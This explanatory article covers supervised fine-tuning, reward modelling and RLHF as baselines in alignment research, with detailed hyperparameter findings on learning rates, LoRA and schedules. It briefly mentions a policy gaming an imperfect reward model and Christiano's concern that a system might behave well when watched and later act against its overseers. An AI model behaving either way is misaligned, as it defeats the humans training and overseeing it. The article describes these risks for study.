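# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as baselines for alignment research: how the pipeline works and how much its settings matter

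## The three-stage pipeline and why it is used as a baseline

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast collection of documents, much of it from the internet. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions or carry out requests. The standard way to turn it into an assistant has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of good responses. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between responses, so that it can give any response a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. Training against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

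The pipeline matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, partly because it is the usual baseline. Researchers who propose a new training method typically report how much it outperforms the pipeline, and the value of that result depends on how well the pipeline was set up.

### One prompt through the pipeline

GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, continues a request as if it were text on a random web page, so it may not do what the request asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example of the same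 failure. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. Such assignments could plausibly follow the request on a web page.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call this rule for choosing the next token the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

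For SFT, a person writes a good answer to the Moon prompt, perhaps two short sentences in words a child knows, and the model is trained to predict that answer token by token. This is the same task as in pretraining, applied to different text. After thousands of such demonstrations, the model responds to a request with text in the form of an answer. The answer may still be poor, and a demonstration doesn't show which of the model's own attempts are better.

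Comparisons supply that information. The SFT model writes several answers to the Moon prompt, perhaps one full of orbital mechanics and another about astronauts taking pictures, and a labeler chooses the better one. Choosing is often much easier than writing a good answer. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number, and it trains until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a score has no meaning on its own.

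In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy, which starts as the SFT model, receives the Moon prompt without an example answer. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. No one reads these answers during training, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very large number of attempts. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but that nobody would choose. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it.

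Ouyang and colleagues used this process to train InstructGPT. Its reply to the Moon prompt, as Axios printed it, was one sentence about people going to the Moon, taking pictures and sending them back to Earth. Training the model required modest human input. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

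### The vocabulary of a training run

Each of these stages changes a model through gradient steps. In one step, the program runs the model on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. In next-token prediction, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The program then works out which direction of change would lower the loss for each of the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and changes each one slightly in that direction.

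The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. If it is too small, the run ends before the model has changed much. If it is too large, the steps overshoot, and the model can lose abilities it had before. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran SFT for one epoch on 116,722 human-written summaries. They used batches of 128, which comes to about 912 gradient steps, and a peak learning rate of 0.000003.

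Settings like these, which are chosen before training starts, are called hyperparameters. The random seed instead fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data, the starting values of any new layer and the tokens drawn during sampling. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, sometimes noticeably so, and a single run is not enough to tell a good method from a lucky one. Huang and colleagues trained with four seeds and kept the failed runs in their analysis.

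The penalty for drifting from the reference model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reference model gives the token "pictures" a probability of 0.2 at some point in the Moon answer and the policy gives it 0.4, the ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the sum of these logarithms over all the tokens of an answer, averaged over many answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely produce. A coefficient, beta, sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward. The higher beta is, the closer the policy stays to the SFT model and the less influence the reward model has.

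### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, based on human comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that he also tried a prototype on language models that year, using an older type of network than today's transformers, and that it did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues got the approach working on language models for continuing text in a given style. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarising Reddit posts, work that Huang and colleagues later reproduced.

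Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from these narrow tasks to the wide range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Their best-known result is that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT more strongly, in 85% (±3) of comparisons. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It also announces that the InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's paid API, the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product.

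The result is narrower than it can sound. The test prompts came largely from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, and the labelers chose which answer they liked better. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, which suggests the result isn't specific to the first group. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix pretraining text back in to limit the drop.

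### How current recipes differ

The openly documented recipes of 2025 and 2026 keep the first stage and change the other two. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, is trained with SFT, then Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives the usual definition of the last stage, in which a fixed, rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. The checker can confirm that a sum is right or that a program passes its tests, but it can't score responses to the Moon prompt, which has no right answer to look up. The Olmo 3 team did, however, extend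 its reinforcement learning to general chat.

Scores for the 32-billion-parameter version show what each stage contributed.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, as a win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

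Ettinger and colleagues describe consistent gains across the stages, which holds for mathematics and programming but not for instruction following or chat. Instruction following got worse after DPO, in the 7-billion-parameter version too, and the drop of 3.3 points is well above the 0.9 points by which IFEval scores typically varied between repeated runs. The chat score fell during reinforcement learning. When the team ran that stage about three times as long, the chat score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT, while most of the mathematics and instruction-following scores rose further. The pipeline therefore has no single level of performance to beat, because its scores depend on the stage, the benchmark and when training stopped.

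In 2026, a common pattern is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checked answers, but many models skip stages or change their order. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open reasoning models used only some of these stages, and two of their examples stopped after SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after such training, lists Apertus 1.5, an open model that went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT. The order may well matter, since the Olmo 3 team got larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT.

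### What a baseline does in an experiment

A baseline shows what researchers would get without the new method. If a new method produces a model that people like, the finding means little until somebody trains the same starting model on comparable data with the standard method. The difference between the two results can fairly be credited to the new method only if the standard method was applied with reasonable care.

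Ouyang and colleagues' paper contains a small example of how effort spent on a baseline can change a comparison. Raw GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the paper's authors therefore each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the text with the best reward-model score was used. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against raw GPT-3 to 71% against the prompted version. InstructGPT still won comfortably, but a method with a smaller lead might not have.

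Researchers also hold the pipeline fixed while they study something else. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how text about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment, reuses the SFT stage (2.1 million examples) and the DPO stage (150,000 preference pairs) of the Olmo 3 recipe but leaves out the reinforcement learning. Reusing a recipe saves researchers from designing their own and makes their results easier to compare with other work. However, the conclusions hold for models with that particular post-training, and adding the missing stage could in principle change them.

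How much effort a baseline needs depends on how sensitive it is to its hyperparameters. A method is sensitive if reasonable default settings perform far worse than the best settings tuning can find. Suppose method A reaches a win rate of 58% with default settings and 60% after tuning, while method B, which is more sensitive, reaches 45% and 62%. A paper that proposes A, tunes it, and runs B once with its defaults will accurately report a 15-point lead for A, even though B would lead by two points if both were tuned.

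Settings vary enough in practice to make this a real concern. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what data a model trained on, trained Olmo 3 with a learning rate of 0.00008 for SFT and 0.000001 for both DPO and reinforcement learning, an eightyfold difference within one pipeline. Huang and colleagues instead used one learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, whereas the original summarisation work had searched for good hyperparameters separately at each stage. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models still beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple baseline, but the larger models had an advantage in size, and the shared learning rate may not be close to the best one.

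Finding the best settings costs money. Ettinger and colleagues explain that theory offers little guidance after pretraining, least of all for reinforcement learning, so they run each stage several times to find the right settings for a given base model. For SFT of the 32-billion-parameter model, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price they use elsewhere, this comes to about $74,000 to tune one hyperparameter at one stage. Smaller models are far cheaper to tune, but researchers have the same incentive to save money at any scale. They run their own method many times while developing it, and they can save money by using a baseline's published settings instead of tuning it again.

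### A basic solution, and what became of it

RLHF's early developers did not regard it as a complete solution to alignment. Christiano calls it a basic solution, and argues that it is hard to work productively on harder alignment problems before basic solutions have been put into practice. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of a system's actions, and because a system might behave well under observation and later act against its overseers. But he writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and so had little interest in the problems that would come after. A proposal to fix RLHF's failures persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Researchers use baselines in general for a similar reason, since they have to show that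 a harder method solves something the simple one does not.

There was also a technical reason to use the pipeline as a baseline, since more ambitious proposals need the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate work they could not assess alone. Both involve learning a reward from a costly human evaluator, and Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe RLHF as a building block for proposals to align systems more capable than people.

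The main criticism of RLHF as a stepping stone is that it has served capabilities more than safety. It turned language models into products and attracted investment, but made little progress on the harder problems. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface and easy access mattered much more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Their views on the investment effect moved closer once it became clear that the critic was measuring it against a total of $200–500 billion a year, but they didn't move closer on whether supervised training would have been enough. Christiano himself warns against treating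 progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and thinks researchers need to argue that such work addresses important failures.

Part of that quarrel is about how much reinforcement learning improves on a baseline of well-executed SFT. The commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained with supervised methods and its successor with PPO, but one commenter pointed out that the models may also have differed in their underlying data. In a cleaner comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. But the SFT model had learned from demonstrations on 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT had also learned from human rankings on 33,000, so some of its lead may come from the additional human labour and not the algorithm.

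## Supervised fine-tuning and its settings

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the three stages, since it needs no reward model and no sampling. Tuning it badly still undermines many results, because the later stages start from the SFT model and many papers use SFT on its own as the baseline.

### The loss

The SFT loss is the mean negative log-probability of the response tokens. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it is

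loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the response. Each probability depends on the prompt and on the earlier tokens of the demonstration, not on anything the model itself would have written. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is about 1.04 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That corresponds to a typical probability of 0.35 per token. A drop of 0.01 nats raises this typical probability by about 1% of its value, say from 0.350 to 0.3535. Many of the differences below are of that size or smaller.

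The model reads the prompt, but a mask removes the prompt tokens from the loss because the model is meant to learn to answer requests, not to write them. The mask can matter a great deal. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on customer-support examples averaging about 5,500 tokens of input and 167 of response. Without the mask, about 97% of the loss would have come from the prompts.

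Validation loss is the same quantity measured on examples held out from training. Most sweeps of SFT settings use it to pick the best run.

### The learning rate

O'Neill and colleagues ran a large sweep of these settings, but its design limits what it can show. They work at Baseten, an inference company that runs and trains models for customers and has a commercial interest in cheaper training. They trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The data came from four customers' tasks, labelled support, leasing, security and docs. For each task, the team and the customer built an evaluator. A model drafted each training response, the evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. Each run made one pass over 5,000 such examples.

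The plan had 1,008 runs. Of these, 720 used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, at five learning rates and four batch sizes. The other 288 used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, at four learning rates and two batch sizes.

The best LoRA learning rate was near 0.001 at every model size in both families. For full fine-tuning it was near 0.00003. Using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate separately for each combination of model, dataset and batch size. The same rate also worked on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model outside the original nine, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On that model, 0.001 was the best of the five rates in 13 of 16 combinations.

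Neighbouring rates in this grid differ by a factor of about three, so a twofold shift in the best rate with model size could have gone unnoticed. The evidence is stronger that using a fixed rate worsens results only slightly.

Training starts to fail abruptly as the learning rate rises. The sweep had 144 LoRA runs at 0.003, only three times the best rate. In 38 of them, the model failed to improve on its validation loss from before training, and in another 24 the loss finished well above its lowest point. The 38 included all 16 runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama at that rate. No run at a lower rate had either problem. The best rate barely depended on model size, but most of the unstable runs were of larger models, so those models had less margin above it.

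Learning rates that are too low are harder to notice, because the loss still falls smoothly. The *LoRA primer* in the documentation of Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning, warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA. That rate would be about 33 times too low by O'Neill and colleagues' numbers.

The Baseten team nearly published a false comparison of this kind. It first ran full fine-tuning of an 80-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.0001, about 2.6 times what its own rule prescribed, and LoRA appeared to be better on that model. Full fine-tuning matched LoRA to within 0.003 nats only after the team lowered the rate to 0.00004.

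The best learning rate also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced the usual AdamW with a newer optimiser, Muon, the best rate for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B fell by a factor of about three.

### The schedule

A schedule changes the learning rate during the run. The main sweep used cosine decay, which lowers the rate from its peak along half a cosine wave. O'Neill and colleagues then repeated part of the sweep with a constant rate, using LoRA on Qwen3-8B with two datasets and three batch sizes, which gives six matched pairs of runs at each learning rate.

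| Peak learning rate | Better schedule | Mean difference in validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Constant, in all six pairs | 0.0175 |
| 0.0003 | About equal | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 | Cosine, in all six pairs | 0.0448 |
| 0.003 | Cosine | 2.03 |

A cosine decay to zero averages half its peak rate, which probably explains much of this. A constant schedule with the same peak therefore moves the model further, which helps only if the peak was too low. At a rate of 0.003, the constant runs ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their best checkpoint, so the decay also kept some of the high-rate runs from collapsing.

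A learning rate copied from a paper is therefore of little use without its schedule. Taking the rate of 0.001 from a cosine run and using it with a constant schedule raised the loss by 0.045 nats here, more than four times the reduction that tuning separately for every model and dataset would have given.

### Batch size and the number of updates

A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, so each update is less noisy, but a fixed dataset then yields fewer updates. With 5,000 examples and one epoch, a batch size of 16 gives about 312 updates and a batch size of 64 gives about 78. If the run with the smaller batch reaches a lower loss, the cause may be the batch size itself or the fact that the model had four times as many updates. Extending the other run to 312 updates doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the runs then differ in data: the longer run needs about 20,000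 examples, or four passes over the same 5,000.

O'Neill and colleagues found lower loss with smaller batches, as expected, so they don't name a best batch size. Too large a batch on a small dataset leaves the model undertrained, while too small a batch makes the updates noisy, which may be why a batch size of 16 worked better than 8 on the docs task. The best learning rate hardly changed with batch size, rising by about 17% per doubling in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in the Llama models. One epoch took the same time to within 10% at every batch size, so in practice memory sets the upper limit on batch size.

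Baseline results should include the number of updates as well as the number of epochs, because two methods that each train for one epoch with different batch sizes have not had equal amounts of training.

### Epochs

Too few passes over the training data (epochs) leave the model undertrained, while too many make it memorise the training responses and predict new ones less well. O'Neill and colleagues compared separate training runs of one, two, four and eight epochs, mostly on the two 8-billion-parameter models. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks.

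On the trained task, the evaluators' scores held steady or rose through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would not have found the version they rated highest. The argument for stopping early is that scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell with more epochs in about half the cases. In the worst case, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task, accuracy dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the starting model. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44.

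Part of this drop may come from the learning rate rather than the repetition. In one eight-epoch run with a constant rate, final validation loss was about the same as with a decaying rate (0.13 against 0.14), but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a single run.

New examples helped more than repeated ones. Training on 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with 15,000 examples, two epochs were better than four in most cases.

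### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of a matrix W, whereas LoRA replaces W with

W + (α/r) × BA,

and trains only A and B. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and it determines how many parameters LoRA adds. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank of 64 gives A and B together about 524,000, or 3% as many. The scale factor α sets how strongly the added matrices count.

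LoRA's main advantage is that it needs less memory than full fine-tuning, because the training program stores gradients and running averages for every weight it trains, and LoRA trains few weights. It also needs only about two-thirds as much arithmetic. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweep, full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the starting model.

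Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on broader data. The team used Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions and responses, and OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. They swept the learning rate separately for every condition. With a high enough rank, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Like Baseten, Thinking Machines benefits commercially if cheap fine-tuning works well, but its claims are easy to check. Hugging Face's guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce them with open-source software.

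The teams disagree about how much higher the learning rate should be for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines put the best LoRA rate at 9.8 times the best full fine-tuning rate across 14 Llama and Qwen models trained on Tülu 3, while O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33. Part of the gap may come from the length of the runs. Matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and short runs need a higher rate to compensate. Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, and the Baseten runs lasted between 78 and 625 steps. The coarse grid of learning rates also matters, because with threefold steps the measured ratio could only be near 10, 33 or 100. O'Neill and colleagues consider the ratio loosely determined and place more trust in the rates themselves.

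#### Rank and alpha

If the rank is too low for the amount of data, the added matrices run out of capacity and learning slows down. Thinking Machines saw this on its long runs, where lower ranks fell behind earlier. Its rough estimate of the limit compares what a network can store, about two bits per parameter, with what a dataset holds, at most about one bit per response token.

O'Neill and colleagues tested ranks from 8 to 128 on two Qwen models and two of their datasets. Validation loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and at most 0.003 higher at rank 32. Rank 128 doubled the number of added parameters but lowered the loss by less than 0.001, a difference too small to trust from runs with one fixed seed. They interpret the higher loss at low ranks as a limit on capacity. By the Thinking Machines estimate, however, even rank 8 on the 8-billion-parameter model, with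 roughly 30 million trainable parameters, had several times the capacity that 15 million response tokens could need. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for every rank, so some of the difference may instead be due to that learning rate suiting rank 64 better.

Sources disagree about how much the best learning rate changes with rank. Thinking Machines found that it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and attributed this to the division by r in the LoRA formula, which makes the first updates the same size at any rank. But *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) starts from the premise that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes. The two positions may be compatible, because some versions of LoRA scale the added matrices differently.

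Changing α is largely another way of changing the learning rate. Thinking Machines shows that under the Adam optimiser, four LoRA settings (α, the initial size of A, and the learning rates of A and B) determine only two independent quantities. One is the size of the first updates, which depends on the product of α, the initial size of A and the learning rate of B. The other is the number of steps it takes to change A substantially. With rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.001, O'Neill and colleagues got the lowest loss at an α of 32. Halving α raised the loss by 0.002 to 0.008 nats, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.001 to 0.004. The best α might well have been different at another learning rate.

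Results also depend on where the matrices are added, though this choice is discussed less often. The original LoRA paper recommended adding them only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines got clearly worse results that way than from adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, even when the number of trainable parameters was about the same. An attention-only LoRA baseline trained at the full fine-tuning learning rate is therefore handicapped by both its choice of layers and its learning rate, neither of which is inherent to LoRA.

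Thinking Machines also found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings, regardless of LoRA's rank. The number of updates can't explain this gap, because both methods used the same number at each batch size.

It remains unclear whether LoRA protects a model's earlier abilities. O'Neill and colleagues found that instruction following declined by similar amounts under LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a study of how the two methods change a model's weights, supports earlier findings that LoRA causes less forgetting. It traces most of the forgetting under LoRA to a few new directions that appear in the weight matrices. The first study measured forgetting with a test of instruction following, while the second measured it partly by how well the model still predicted pretraining text.

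### Choosing between runs by validation loss

Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but people care about the quality of the responses. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether loss is related to quality in 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model responded to 200 held-out prompts from its task, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 graded the responses by the customer's criteria.

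When the model, the dataset and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning were held fixed, runs with lower validation loss tended to score better. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if ordering the runs from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from best to worst score, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. The −0.38 was weak because of two tasks on which the eight runs had nearly equal losses, so there was little to rank. Validation loss is therefore a reasonable guide for picking a learning rate or batch size.

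Loss does not reliably predict scores across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received lower scores. Loss per token is also hard to compare across families because they split text into different tokens. The average support response is 167 tokens long for Qwen and 129 for Llama. If both models gave the whole response the same probability, with a total loss of 20 nats, the loss per token would be 0.12 for Qwen and 0.16 for Llama. This difference doesn't explain Llama's lower loss, because Llama used fewer tokens than Qwen or about as many on all four tasks, which would raise its loss per token or leave it about the same. Llama models were apparently better at predicting the text and worse at doing the task.

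Even the result within one recipe may overstate how well validation loss predicts a model's score. Every training response had already passed the evaluator that later judged the models, so a model that imitates those responses closely should score well almost by construction. Ordinary demonstrations vary in quality, so a model can lower its validation loss by accurately predicting mediocre answers.

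### Finding the learning rate more cheaply

Testing a learning rate normally takes a full training run. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) propose TipSweep, a search that takes less compute. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, 16 in a small Llama model and 32 in many models of around 7 billion parameters. TipSweep freezes every block except the last, trains that block at each candidate rate, and converts the best rate into one for the whole model.

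The conversion depends on how the computer stores the weights. With 32-bit numbers, the best learning rate for training k blocks is about 1/k of the best rate for training one. Chen and colleagues explain that each block contributes about equally to the fall in loss at each step, so the fall is proportional to k times the learning rate. Dividing the rate by k therefore keeps the fall constant.

Some training programs save memory by storing weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.01, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding wipes out any update smaller than about 0.00003. Lowering the learning rate therefore shrinks the updates and also reduces the share of weights that change at all. The fall in loss becomes proportional to k times the square of the learning rate, and the best rate falls as 1/√k instead of 1/k.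 When Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by rounding up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average, the best rate followed the 1/k rule again.

For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a 32-block model for programming, the search with 32-bit weights gave a learning rate of 0.00024 for the last block, or 0.0000076 for the full model after dividing by 32. With 16-bit weights and the same data, the procedure gave 0.000061 for the full model, which is eight times as high. Papers that report a learning rate therefore also need to report the precision of the weights.

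The time saved grows with the number of candidates, because the frozen blocks process each batch only once for all of them. On one high-end GPU with 16-bit weights, testing five rates and then training the full model took 2.2 hours, compared with 7.4 GPU-hours for five full runs. With twenty rates, it took 3.0 hours compared with 29.5. A second version runs the search on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It needs 337 GB of disk space and took 9.6 hours for ten rates. The final run still required the larger GPU.

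The converted rate is only approximate. In a full sweep of DeepSeek-Coder with 32-bit weights, the rate with the lowest training loss was twice the converted one. This made little practical difference. Over three seeds, models trained at the converted rate solved 59.3% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 60.0% at the rate from the full sweep. The gap is about one problem, since each problem is worth 0.6 points.

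The same experiment shows that choosing a learning rate by a benchmark score is risky. With 16-bit weights, the rate that scored highest in the full sweep reached 64.0% on the seed used to select it, but only 57.3% and 56.7% on two others. The converted rate scored between 57.3% and 60.4% on all three seeds.

### General assistant training

The customer tasks in the Baseten sweep differ from assistant training in ways that could change the best settings. The 8-billion-parameter starting model had probably already learned to follow instructions, since it scored 0.78 on IFEval, whereas the first stage of the pipeline has to teach this skill. The responses for each task also all satisfied one evaluator, while a general dataset mixes many writers, styles and kinds of request, and often has hundreds of thousands of examples. The decline in instruction following after two epochs may also be specific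 to narrow data, since general demonstrations keep giving the model practice in following instructions.

Chen and colleagues' sweeps allow a direct comparison for full fine-tuning because they include one of the same models on Tülu 3. Chen and colleagues trained all the transformer blocks and froze the input and output layers.

| Sweep | Model | Data | Updates | Schedule | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
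| O'Neill and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Customer tasks | 78 or 312 | Cosine | About 0.00003 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Llama-3.2-1B | Tülu 3 | 10,000 | Constant | 0.0000054 |
| Chen and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Llama-3.2-1B | Tülu 3 | 10,000 | Constant | 0.000031 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32-bit weights | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Programming | About 2,300 | Cosine | 0.000015 |
| Chen and colleagues, 16-bit weights | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Programming | About 2,300 | Cosine | 0.000061 |

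The best learning rate varies elevenfold across these rows. With 32-bit weights, the rate for the small Llama model on general data is less than a fifth of the rate on customer tasks. The change of data doesn't explain the whole difference, since the run on general data was also far longer and had no decay. But a researcher who took 0.00003 as a universal default for full fine-tuning could easily start several times too high. There is less evidence for or against the LoRA rate of 0.001. The Thinking Machines sweep on Tülu 3 supports a stable ratio between the rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and it also found that the best rates varied with model width, differently for Llama and Qwen.

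None of the sweeps on Tülu 3 included a comparison of the resulting responses by people or a model judge. Thinking Machines measured loss instead of evaluating sampled answers because loss gives cleaner results, and Chen and colleagues used training and validation loss. The sweeps don't show whether, for a general assistant, the SFT run with the lowest loss also produces the answers people prefer or gives reinforcement learning the best start.

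## Training the reward model

PPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores, including any errors in them, so a poor reward model can make PPO look like a poor algorithm.

### From choices to scores

Each training example has three parts: a prompt, the response a labeler chose, and the response the labeler rejected. The reward model gives the chosen response a score r₁ and the rejected one a score r₂. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

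p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

This probability, p, is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's. The loss is −ln p, averaged over the comparisons in a batch.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so p is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had preferred the other response, p would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

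A comparison changes the model more when the model assigned a lower probability to its label. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is −(1 − p), or −0.31 in the example. The slope is −0.02 when the chosen response already leads by 4 points and −0.98 when it trails by 4 points. Most of the change during training therefore comes from comparisons that the model still gets wrong or scores closely.

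Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds. Across the seeds, the standard deviation was 0.003 for validation accuracy but 2.4 for the mean score. The usual fix is to compute the mean score of the human-written reference responses after training and subtract it from every score. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average reference response.

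That fix removes one constant for the whole dataset, but the loss allows a different constant for every prompt because it never compares answers to different prompts. This is a problem when several reward models score the same response and the program takes the lowest or the middle score. A model whose scores happen to run low on some prompt would always supply the lowest score for that prompt. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on the square of r₁ + r₂. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 have the same difference as 1.2 and 0.4 but add up to zero, so the penalty favours them. Unlike the constants, the size of the differences isn't arbitrary, and it matters in reinforcement learning because the coefficient beta weighs the KL penalty against it.

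### Construction and number of epochs

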